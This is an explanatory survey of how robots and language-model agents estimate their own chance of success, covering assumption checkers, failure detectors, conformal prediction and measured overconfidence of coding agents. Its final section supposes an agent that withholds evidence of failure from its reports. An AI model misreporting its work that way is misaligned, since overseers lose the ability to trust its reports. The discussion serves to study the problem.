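In the grid maze, the robot had to reach its goal within a set number of moves and without too many collisions. It planned with a Markov decision process, a model that might not match the maze it was in. Even when the model matched, the robot's movements were unreliable, and each sensor gave a wrong reading 1% of the time. The Sawyer arm had to move nine blocks of different shapes and colours into a set arrangement within 300 seconds.

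The method only works if broken assumptions coincide with poor performance. The researchers tested this in the navigation task by comparing each run's completion time with the number of violations detected per unit of time. Dividing by time matters because a slow run would otherwise have more violations just by lasting longer. The correlations were 0.778, 0.874, 0.802 and 0.890 in the four mazes, so the violation rate accounted for roughly 61% to 79% of the variation in completion time. The simulator stopped any run that reached 400 seconds, so the slowest runs would have taken longer than their recorded times.

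These correlations are strong, but the researchers had introduced faults that their checkers could detect. They varied camera noise, camera distortion, wheel speed and wheel bias (a tendency to drift left or right), each of which has its own checker. The correlations therefore show that the checkers track the harm from those faults, but not whether they would track the harm from a fault nobody had thought of.

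In all three tasks, the method predicted a much lower average probability of success for runs that later failed than for runs that succeeded, and it separated the two well by halfway through the mission. It separated them much earlier in the navigation and block tasks, where the camera covered the whole workspace, so the robot could detect many problems before they had any effect. In the grid maze, the robot had to move around to discover that its map was wrong.

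The researchers also made predictions with each kind of checker alone. Alignment checkers separated successes from failures earlier than progress checkers did, especially in the navigation and block tasks. This is to be expected, because a robot that has just started has made little progress to measure.

The generous time limit may have made the block task easier to predict. The arm took about nine seconds to move a block under normal conditions, and by the researchers' count, no arrangement needed more than 18 moves. Even the hardest arrangement should therefore have taken about 162 seconds, little more than half the limit. The robot would fail mainly when its camera was bad, so the method mostly had to recognise a bad camera.

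### Changes during the task

Conditions stayed the same throughout those test runs. The researchers also described six runs in which conditions changed partway through: three in the navigation task, one in the grid maze and two with the Sawyer arm. Because there was only one run of each kind, they illustrate how the predictions behave but can't establish how often they are right.

In one navigation run, the camera worked normally for 60 seconds and then became noisy. As soon as it did, the alignment checkers detected violations and the prediction based on them dropped. The prediction based on progress stayed high for much longer because the robot had made good progress before the change. In another run, the researchers started with a noisy camera and then fixed it. The alignment checkers again responded almost immediately, but the progress checkers took a long time to predict success because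 the first minute had gone so badly. When the Sawyer arm's camera settings changed after 54 seconds, all the predictions fell quickly.

In the grid maze, new walls appeared near the robot at its 15th move. One alignment checker detected them at the next move, and the alignment prediction fell, but only for two moves, because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. That satisfied another of its assumptions, which outweighed the detection of the new walls. After move 29, the robot began to hit the walls frequently. None of the alignment checkers tested for collisions, so the alignment prediction didn't reflect them until move 36. One of the progress checkers counted collisions, and the progress prediction dropped sharply as they accumulated. The robot's predictions in this run were best when it used both kinds of checker.

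### A damaged wheel and a broken checker

In the remaining navigation run, the fault was worse than any in the robot's records. After 60 seconds, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles when it tried to go straight. They set the wheel bias to −4.5 (one caption gives −4.0), outside the range of −2 to 2 used in the training runs. The alignment checkers detected the violations, but the robot still predicted that it would arrive on time. Its predictions began to fall only after a long delay, whichever checkers it used.

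Part of the reason is that the method always treats the nearest stored moments as relevant, however different they are from the current one. If all three neighbours in the worked example had been more than 5 away, each would have had a raw weight of 0.5, and therefore a third of the total. The robot would have reported a 67% chance of success without indicating that it had never experienced anything similar.

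The checkers may also have failed to show how severe the damage was, because in the first version of the navigation robot they gave only true or false at each moment. Such a checker can show that the robot isn't moving straight, but not whether it is drifting slightly or going in circles. The most similar past moments could then come from runs in which the robot drifted a little and still reached its charger.

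The other failure occurred in a run with the Sawyer arm, when a person spent the first 60 seconds moving each block just as the robot tried to pick it up. One alignment checker should have detected that objects on the table were moving, but it didn't work properly, and nothing similar had happened in the training runs. The alignment checkers therefore predicted success, although the robot would have failed if the person had continued.

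The progress checkers did better because the robot kept having to try again. Within 30 to 40 seconds, both the progress prediction and the combined prediction gave a high probability of failure. After a minute the person stopped, and the robot finished less than 100 seconds later. The combined prediction recovered faster than the progress prediction.

Since the robot succeeded in the end, a score that compared predictions with outcomes would count the alignment checkers' prediction as correct, even though it came true only because the person stopped. An evaluator who wants to know whether the checkers work also has to look at what they detected.

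### A second model to check the first

A supervisor could cope with wrong predictions if she knew which ones to doubt. Cao and colleagues tried to provide this in their work on meta-assessment by training a second model to estimate the probability that the first model's prediction is correct. The first model predicts success if its stated probability is above 0.5 and failure otherwise. The second uses four features:

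| Feature | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest stored moments | Similar past experience should make a prediction more reliable |
| Probability of the predicted outcome | A prediction of 95% should be right more often than one of 55% |
| Time used so far, as a share of the predicted total | Less can change late in a run |
| Share of the task completed | Less work remains that could go wrong |

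In the worked example, the first model predicts success with a probability of 0.8, and the robot has used 60 of a predicted 215 seconds, or 28%. If the model had given success a probability of 0.3, it would have predicted failure, and the second feature would be 0.7. Cao and colleagues sometimes describe the third feature as a ratio to the performance standard, but their formula divides by the predicted total.

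They used a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Each tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance is above some value. They split 66,826 recorded moments from the navigation task into three sets, one to train the first model, one to train the second and one to test both. They split the moments recorded from the Sawyer arm the same way.

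The second model needs extra training data, so Cao and colleagues also gave that data to the first model to see whether it would improve as much.

| | Navigation: AUC | Navigation: calibration error | Blocks: AUC | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model with the extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

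The second model was well calibrated in both tasks, but the simpler baselines, Platt calibration and isotonic regression, were calibrated about as well. The second model's apparent advantage is in AUC, which those methods hardly change.

However, the first model's AUC measures how well it separates tasks that succeed from tasks that fail, while the second model's AUC measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The rise from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore doesn't mean that the robot became that much better at recognising which tasks it would complete.

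The robot could combine the second model with the first to predict success. If the first predicts failure and the second gives that prediction a 10% chance of being right, the combined estimate is a 90% chance of success. An AUC calculated from these estimates could be compared with the first model's. Cao and colleagues left it to future work to find the best way to combine the models.

The navigation results also suggest a simpler alternative, which is to recalibrate the first model after training it on extra data. The extra data raised its AUC to 0.985 but left a calibration error of 3.9%, and recalibration might have fixed most of that. Cao and colleagues did not test this, because they applied the two baseline methods only to the model without the extra data. For the blocks, the first model's calibration error was still 17.1% with the extra data, so there was more error to correct.

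The second model needed more than one feature to work well. In the navigation task, its AUC was between 0.567 and 0.686 with one feature, between 0.860 and 0.925 with three, and 0.939 with all four. In the block task, leaving out the first model's stated probability lowered the AUC only from 0.948 to 0.941. Leaving out the distance to past experience lowered it to 0.912, although calibration improved slightly. The familiarity of the situation was therefore more useful than the first model's confidence for judging whether a prediction about the blocks was right.

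### Unfamiliar conditions

Cao and colleagues split their data at the level of the whole collection and report no test of the second model on a kind of fault missing from its training. Its good scores therefore show only that it can assess predictions in conditions like those in its training data. The distance feature might help it rate the prediction about the damaged wheel as unreliable, since a robot in unfamiliar conditions should be far from its past experience, but the scores don't establish this.

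It might not. If the checkers give the same outputs for a robot that drifts and one that circles, the distance will be small and the second model will treat the situation as familiar. The problem is worse for the moved blocks, because the robot's alignment readings looked normal with the relevant checker broken. The distance could be small there too.

The second model may overestimate the first model's accuracy even when the distance is large. A decision tree can only split between values in its training data, so it treats all distances beyond its last split the same way. Suppose the first model was right 70% of the time at the largest distances in the training data. If the other features stayed the same, the second model could keep reporting about 70% however far the robot moved beyond those distances.

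The other features could eventually reveal the fault. Suppose the circling robot has been driving for 150 seconds and its predicted total travel time is still 200 seconds. It has used 75% of that time but may have covered only 30% of the distance. The second model could learn to treat a prediction of success as unreliable when these figures are so far apart. But this is the same kind of evidence that progress checkers provide, and it would come just as late.

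A direct test would be to train both models without any wheel-fault runs, then measure how well the second model evaluates predictions about those runs. The navigation data would have allowed this test because they cover normal operation and eight abnormal conditions, two of which (camera noise alone and camera distortion alone) involve no wheel fault.

The work on self-assessment "without breaking the robot" needs no examples of faults, because Cao and colleagues trained detectors only on checker outputs from normal runs. Each detector learns a region that contains most of the normal outputs and measures how far a new set of outputs lies outside it. They tried four algorithms, including one that draws the tightest convex boundary around the normal data. The AUC for separating normal from abnormal moments was 0.959 to 0.968 in the navigation task and 0.893 to 0.932 for the Sawyer arm. These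 figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned each algorithm and reported its best score.

Combining the outputs of many checkers was more reliable than using any single checker. Even in normal runs, the navigation robot often violated the assumption that it was steadily approaching its charger, because a good path can lead away from the charger for a while. An alarm based on that checker alone would often go off when nothing was wrong. Camera noise led to frequent violations of 11 assumptions, a pattern the detector could easily distinguish from normal operation.

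Such a detector would help with the damaged wheel. It doesn't have to estimate how much a fault will slow the robot, so it can flag a fault worse than any the robot has encountered. The robot could then report that conditions are abnormal and that it has no basis for predicting the outcome, which is better than falsely predicting success. But the detector can't tell a harmless abnormality from a serious one, and it depends on the same checkers. If the checker for moving objects is broken, the detector may also miss a person who keeps moving the blocks.

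*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies the same principle to a learned policy, which has no written assumptions. Its detector learns from camera images of normal runs instead of checker outputs, and the robot starts a recovery behaviour when the detector finds an anomaly.

### The cost of the checkers

Writing checkers takes a lot of work. The navigation robot's mapper, planner and controller took about 1,100 lines of code, while its self-assessment took more than 2,700. The researchers acknowledge that lines of code are an imperfect measure, but the comparison matched their experience that the self-assessment took more effort than the behaviour it assessed. They could have spent that effort improving the robot's performance at its task.

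Whether it is better to improve a robot's behaviour or add self-assessment depends on how bad failures are. Suppose a robot succeeds in seven missions out of ten, and its designers have time for one improvement. They can improve its behaviour so that it succeeds in eight, or add self-assessment that makes it refuse two of the three missions it would fail, along with one it would have completed. If a success earns 1 point, a failed attempt loses *C* points and a refusal scores 0, the robot scores 8 − 2*C* with better behaviour and 6 − *C* with self-assessment. The scores are equal when *C* is 2. If *C* is 0.5, better behaviour gives the higher score, 7 against 5.5, but if *C* is 5, self-assessment does, 1 against −2.

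The researchers tried to reduce the effort required by using only some of the navigation robot's checkers. They compared the full set with subsets that each tested only the sensors, the environment, the motors and wheels, all the inputs or all the outputs. Even at the start of the task, every subset separated successes from failures much better than guessing, though the subsets for outputs and for the motors and wheels were weaker than the others. After 10% of the task, all the subsets did well. The five sensor checkers performed best for the effort they required.

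The checkers for different assumptions overlap. If the camera is noisy, the robot's estimate of its own position jumps around, so it may appear to be moving at the wrong speed even when its wheels are fine. A checker for wheel speed can therefore respond to a camera fault.

The test also favoured the sensor checkers. The researchers combined faults in four ways, each pairing a camera fault with a wheel fault, so the sensor checkers had something to detect whenever the faults were large enough. If the main problem had been furniture in the way or an obstacle that the camera couldn't distinguish from the floor, five checkers that tested only the camera might have missed it. The researchers don't recommend sensor checkers for every robot. Their result shows that designers can leave out many checkers if they know which faults to expect, but a robot most needs warnings about the faults they don't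 expect.

Overlapping checkers can also protect the robot from false alarms. In one run with the Sawyer arm, the lighting changed slightly by accident after 20 seconds. The checkers for brightness and for the state of the table reported violations, but the ones for missing or hidden blocks did not. Similar combinations had occurred in training, so the robot continued to predict success, and it finished in just under a minute. If a designer had removed the checkers that seemed redundant to save effort, the robot could have been left with only the false alarms.

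Designers also need to understand how an algorithm works to list its assumptions. Many lack this knowledge, which is difficult to get if they downloaded the algorithm as part of a standard software package. The researchers suggest that the developers of common robotics tools could publish a list of assumptions or a set of checkers with each tool for designers to reuse. They also compare checkers to the tests that programmers write alongside their code, which often lead to better code in less time. They hypothesise that having to state assumptions may help designers notice flaws in the robot's behaviour earlier, but they have no measurements to support this.

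### Using the checkers to choose what to do

A robot with several ways to do a task can use self-assessment to improve its performance directly. Pedersen and Crandall's *AlegAATr the Bandit* describes an algorithm that uses checkers to predict how well each behaviour would work in the current situation. In its simplest form, the algorithm chooses the behaviour with the best prediction and repeats the process as conditions change.

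In one of Pedersen and Crandall's tests, a simulated robot had to arrange blocks on a table, some of them face down, out of reach or too close together. Every five seconds, the robot chose whether to deal with these problems itself, ask a bystander to fix them or ask the bystander to do the whole job. The researchers compared its choices with those of 12 people who controlled the same robot by clicking buttons.

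The algorithm was significantly faster than the people when the simulated bystander did whatever the robot asked. When the bystander only fixed problems or ignored the robot, the differences weren't significant. The algorithm usually had the robot ask for help first, then do the work itself if it got no response after about half a minute. The people mostly had the robot do everything. The algorithm's advantage may therefore have come largely from having the robot ask for help, and a simple rule of asking first and giving up after 30 seconds might have done as well.

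Pedersen and Crandall also tested how many checkers the algorithm needed, using repeated games in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other. One version used 19 checkers and extensive training, and another used six checkers and less training. Both did at least as well overall as the three algorithms they competed against. But the six-checker version had an extra strategy to choose from and learned from the rewards it received during the game, so its performance doesn't show that six checkers predict as well as 19. Pedersen and Crandall report that its predictions were less accurate but good enough to guide its choices.

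Choosing between behaviours requires less accuracy than reporting a forecast to a person. Suppose a robot predicts that it will place six blocks in a minute with one method and four with another, when the true figures are four and two. It will still choose the better method, but a supervisor who plans around its forecast will be two blocks short.

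## Self-assessment in learned robot policies and language-model agents

Many newer robots use one large network, called a vision-language-action model, to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" into movements. Researchers typically take a network trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. These robots have no separate mapper, planner and controller whose assumptions a designer could check, and nobody can list the network's assumptions. The network usually has no explicit model of the task either, so the robot can't simulate the task before starting.

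Learned robot policies can attempt tasks they weren't trained for, but they often fail at them. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these policies, reports typical success rates of 80–90% on tasks from the training data and 30–60% on new ones. To warn a person in time, the robot needs evidence from inside the network or from the movements it produces. Language models that plan a robot's actions or write software also lack a list of assumptions, but a person can ask them how likely they are to succeed.

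### Confidence from action probabilities

Some robot policies pick each movement from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, much as a language model picks its next word. OpenVLA, for example, gives every candidate token a probability and picks one token for each dimension of the movement. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses the average probability of the chosen tokens as the robot's confidence that it will complete the task. If an arm moves in three dimensions and the chosen tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the robot's confidence is 0.7.

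These probabilities describe the next movement, not the whole task. They may still predict task success, because a policy tends to assign high probabilities in situations like those in its training, where it is also more likely to succeed. But a robot that misidentifies a mug can assign high probabilities to every movement towards the wrong one.

The study proposes two ways to improve the estimate. One is to reword the instruction several times ("pick up the coffee cup", "grab the mug") and average the confidence over the versions, while the robot follows the original. Averaging consistently reduced calibration error. The other is to apply Platt calibration to each dimension of movement separately. Nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, while few include turning the wrist, so one correction may not suit both. The study tested four policies, all in simulation and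 all trained further on the test tasks.

Token probabilities also separate successes from failures poorly. *SAFE* compares four scores based on token probabilities for two policies. On tasks not used to train the detectors, the best score had an average AUC of 0.62 and the others were between 0.54 and 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Other policies, such as π0, have no token probabilities to average. They use flow matching, which turns random noise, step by step, into a smooth movement. Because the noise differs each time, the policy can produce several movements for the same image, and the robot can measure how much they vary. In the *SAFE* experiments, variation among ten movements gave an average AUC of 0.71. Producing ten movements instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long, and a token-based version, π0-FAST, 2.2 times as long.

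A related method, STAC, compares plans over time. A policy often plans a second or two ahead, carries out the first part and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the first plan moves the arm left at a given moment and the next moves it right, the policy may be failing. However, neither method can detect a mistake the policy makes consistently, because if all ten movements lead to the wrong mug, they will still agree.

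### Reading the network's internal features

The *SAFE* detector reads the activity in the network's last layer, just before the network produces a movement. In a plot of this activity for π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks, failing runs moved into the same region, whatever the task. In one example, the activity entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

A small second network learns to recognise the pattern. The simpler version gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values. A run with 15 moments at 0.1 scores 1.5, while a run with 10 moments at 0.1 and 5 at 0.9 scores 5.5. The network learns from whole runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each run started to go wrong. The other version has a memory of earlier moments. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

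The table gives the average AUC in simulation. "Familiar" tasks appeared in the detector's training, and "new" ones did not.

| Evidence | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, best score (two policies only) | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Variation among ten movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from stored features, best measure | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 |
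| *SAFE*, version with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The network's internal features clearly contain useful evidence, but the case for training a detector on them is weaker, because measuring how close the current features are to those of past successes and failures works nearly as well. The simpler trained detector's lead over the distance measures on new tasks comes mostly from one benchmark, where it scored 0.85 against 0.71. Each test there held back only one of four tasks per robot. Across the other three combinations of policy and benchmark, the detector averaged 0.76 and the distance measures 0.75. On a real arm, with 60 runs collected for each of 13 tasks, the simpler detector did best, but the detector with memory was about level with the best distance measure.

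These AUC figures use the highest score in the whole run, so they don't show how early a warning comes. When the researchers compared the alarms with when a person judged that a run had failed, some alarms came early enough to allow intervention. In the examples from the real arm, though, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. The results are therefore better evidence that a robot can recognise a failure than that it can predict one.

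To turn the score into an alarm, the researchers use the scores of successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of the run. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a limit that new cases will stay within with a chosen probability. If the designer chooses a 10% false-alarm rate, at most 10% of new successful runs should cross the threshold at any point. The method does not limit missed failures, since a detector that gave every run the same score would raise no false alarms and detect no failures.

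The limit also holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. The researchers set it on familiar tasks and then applied it to new ones, where successful runs might have higher scores. A robot with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% could therefore stop much more often on an unfamiliar task.

### Learning from successes alone

*SAFE* needs failed runs for training, but no one can collect examples of every way a robot can fail. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe a policy for putting a square part on a peg that dropped the part early or late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted in several positions. Their system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs and treats anything sufficiently different as a failure.

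They compared several ways to measure the difference. The most consistent one trains a network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to be far from the centre of the curve, and the square of that distance is the failure score. This method took about 0.04 seconds per decision, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it generated 256 plans each time.

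Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a detector flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms. A designer choosing a detector before seeing the results can expect somewhat lower accuracy. The tests on real arms had only 50 runs, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

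The main weakness of these detectors, as with those that Cao and colleagues trained on normal runs, is that they can flag an unfamiliar situation as a failure when it isn't one. In simulation, the researchers moved the camera up by 10 centimetres during the run, and the thresholds set under normal conditions still worked. On the real robots, they crumpled the towel in a folding task and put a blue spatula beside it, and in a cleaning task they replaced the white or grey towel with a green one. With the same kind of thresholds, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

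Setting new thresholds for each situation helped, but this requires successful runs in that situation, and a robot facing it for the first time has none. Xu and colleagues also note that the robot often moved slowly or jerkily when it succeeded in these conditions, so an alarm was perhaps justified in some of those runs, depending on the performance standard.

This weakness matters more for a policy meant to do many tasks, because it will often face unfamiliar situations that it can handle. *SAFE* adapted the two best FAIL-Detect scores to several tasks at once. One score's AUC fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones, and the other's fell from 0.75 to 0.66.

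### From a familiarity score to a probability

A person deciding whether to let a robot continue may need to know its chance of success, which an alarm doesn't give. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability from a policy's internal features. It uses successful demonstrations to measure how familiar each moment is, then uses a small set of successful and failed runs to convert familiarity into a probability.

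Their measure of familiarity relies on coin flips. They give each moment in the demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s and train a network to predict the list from the features. Because the lists are random, the network can learn only the average of the lists for similar moments. If a situation occurred only once, the network can reproduce its list exactly, and the mean square of its outputs is 1. If it occurred *n* times, the +1s and −1s partly cancel out, and the mean square is 1/*n* on average, or about 0.25 for 4 occurrences and 0.01 for 100. High scores therefore indicate unfamiliar situations.

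The network also receives the number of steps since the run began, because the same position can be normal at one stage and a bad sign at another. An open gripper is expected before the robot grasps a mug but not after it should have lifted the mug. However, a robot that starts late but works normally may look unfamiliar because the network compares it with a later stage of the task.

Huang and colleagues report that their method gave better estimates during the task than other methods did on simulated benchmarks. In one benchmark, the robot handed the task to an expert when its confidence was low, and more tasks succeeded than without handoffs. Random handoffs would probably help too, because the expert would take over some failing runs, so the value of the confidence estimate is how many more tasks succeed with it than with the same number of random handoffs.

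### Asking for help through conformal prediction

A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea for robots whose plans come from a language model, with a system called KnowNo. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl the person means, but it should not ask about every instruction.

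The language model first proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The system then asks the model which option is right and records the probability it gives each letter. The system compares single letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the designers collect example scenes and mark the right option in each. (Researchers call this a calibration set, although its purpose here is to set a threshold.) The score for a scene is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With *N* scenes and an acceptable error rate of ε, the threshold is the score at this position, counting from the smallest:

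k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 19 scenes and 90% coverage, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, it keeps both and asks the person to choose. If they get 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

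The 90% comes from ranking the scores. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. If it takes one of the first 18, it is no higher than the threshold, and the right option is on the robot's list. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it requires enough scenes. With only eight, the formula gives a position of nine, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option.

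The 90% is also an average over all the sets of scenes the designers might have collected, and one unlucky set could give a much worse threshold. A set of 19 has a 1% chance of giving true coverage below about 70%, according to the formula Ren and colleagues use for a single set. With the 400 scenes they collected, there is a 1% chance that coverage is below about 86%. They also set a slightly stricter threshold so that coverage would reach the target with 99% probability. Labelling 400 scenes took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

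Tasks with several steps need a different calculation, because errors accumulate. If a robot had a 90% chance of listing the right option at each of five independent steps, it would list the right option at all five only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each example by the lowest probability the model assigned to the right option at any step. With a threshold based on these scores, the robot's lists include the right option at every step of the task with the chosen probability.

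### How often the robot has to ask

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot that did jobs in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Robot asked for help | 58% of steps | 67% of jobs |
| Task completed without any help | 38% | 51% |

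The plans met both targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its jobs because it couldn't always carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that it can. KnowNo detects when an instruction is ambiguous or the planner is unsure, but it doesn't assess whether the robot's gripper can hold the bowl. The robot would need a separate estimate for that, such as one from a failure detector.

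Reaching these targets required frequent help. The sorting robot asked at least one question in 92% of its 50 trials. Ren and colleagues tuned a simpler method, which adds options until their total probability passes a limit, to produce the same share of correct plans, and it asked in every trial. In the kitchen, the simpler method asked for help with 81% of jobs.

The success target applies to the robot and the person together, so a poor planner can meet it by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of content, the system still reached the 85% target but asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. To assess the robot's judgement, a supervisor therefore needs to know how often it asks for help as well as how often it succeeds.

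The guarantee also depends on the person recognising and choosing the right option. If she misunderstands one question in ten, the success rate can fall below the target even though the robot's lists contain the right option as often as promised. The text given to the language model must also mention every relevant object. If the vision system doesn't detect the metal bowl, the robot has no reason to ask which bowl she means.

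New scenes must come from the same mix as the calibration scenes. Even then, the target is an average, like the 99% requirement for sunny weather in the MindfuL example. The robot can meet that target while often missing the right option for rare, dangerous instructions. A designer who cares most about dangerous instructions needs enough examples of them to set a separate threshold.

### Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

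KnowNo uses the probabilities that a language model gives to a few options. A language-model agent that fixes software may take dozens of steps, often without a list of possible actions to choose from. The simplest way to assess such an agent is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check substantial changes to existing programs.

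For each task, one agent wrote a change to the program, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the change would work. Before the task, the second agent could read the program but not run or alter it. During the task, it saw the first agent's work so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change but could not run the tests. The table shows the average estimates.

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
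|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The estimates were too high in every case except one, when Claude's fell to 17% late in the task. Claude's confidence fell on both successful and failed tasks, so the drop was little use as a warning of failure. Its AUC at that point was 0.52, so stopping the runs with the lowest estimates would have been little better than stopping runs at random. Gemini's AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last checks, while GPT's stayed near 0.53.

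Being able to examine the finished change did not reliably improve the agents' estimates of success. Estimates made before the task had AUCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, while those made afterwards, with the change available, had AUCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, these differences could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewing agent raises its estimate of success when a code change looks plausible. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% before the work started, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing tidy code, but the change failed.

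Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the true success rates. In another task, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, but this change also failed. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

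For GPT, the bug-hunting instruction seems to have made the reviewer more pessimistic but no better at telling failed changes from successful ones. Its estimates fell by 12 percentage points for failed changes and 11 for successful ones. Applying Platt calibration to the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with bug-hunting, but this requires a record of past results. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failures than for successes, as a supervisor would want, but the samples were again too small to rule out chance. Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

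Asking several models for a second opinion also has limits. Before the task, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but that shared prediction was right only 13% of the time. When they looked for bugs after the task, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's changes higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets.

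### Updating during the work

Barkan and colleagues, who found that all the models they tested were overconfident about short programming tasks, also gave ten models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, so their estimates at first became better at separating successes from failures. That improvement disappeared as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step. Models that reasoned at length before answering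 did no better than the others.

These results seem to contradict the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.5, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate one. An agent that has spent 50 calls on a solution may judge it differently from one reading the record for the first time. Neither experiment isolates that effect, so a developer can't assume that an agent's confidence will fall when it runs into difficulty. Both studies used models available by early 2026, and later models may behave differently.

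### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether language models learn from their results to expect failure about as often as they fail. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, which stayed in its conversation for the next decision.

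The researchers used all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine contracts, each either feasible or infeasible for the model, so that it could do exactly half of them on average. A model that accepted every contract would break even, and one with perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

At the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more over successive contracts.

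The improvement came mainly from greater caution. Sonnet 3.5's AUC did not rise, so it was no better at recognising which contracts it could fulfil. It could already rank them to some extent, and it began declining those it ranked as least likely to succeed. A model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds in 65% of those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per offer, even if it still estimates a 75% chance of success for an average contract.

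Experience can therefore improve an agent's decisions while its stated probabilities remain wrong. However, the test was simpler than ordinary work. The researchers used only problems that either all or none of the original models had solved, which removed many borderline cases. They also instructed the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and told them the result of every job they accepted. An agent whose failures are discovered weeks later has much less to learn from.

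### Inaccurate and insincere reports

An agent that states a 73% chance of success when its true rate is 35% may have made a bad estimate, or it may have left evidence of failure out of its report. The two problems look the same in a table of predictions and outcomes. Better evidence or recalibration can correct a bad estimate, but an agent that withholds evidence needs an incentive to disclose it.

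Barkan and colleagues found some evidence that the reports in their experiment were sincere. The models accepted contracts above a fairly consistent level of stated confidence and declined those below it, as they would if the stated figure were guiding the decision. But each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it might have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had asked for the estimate and the decision separately.

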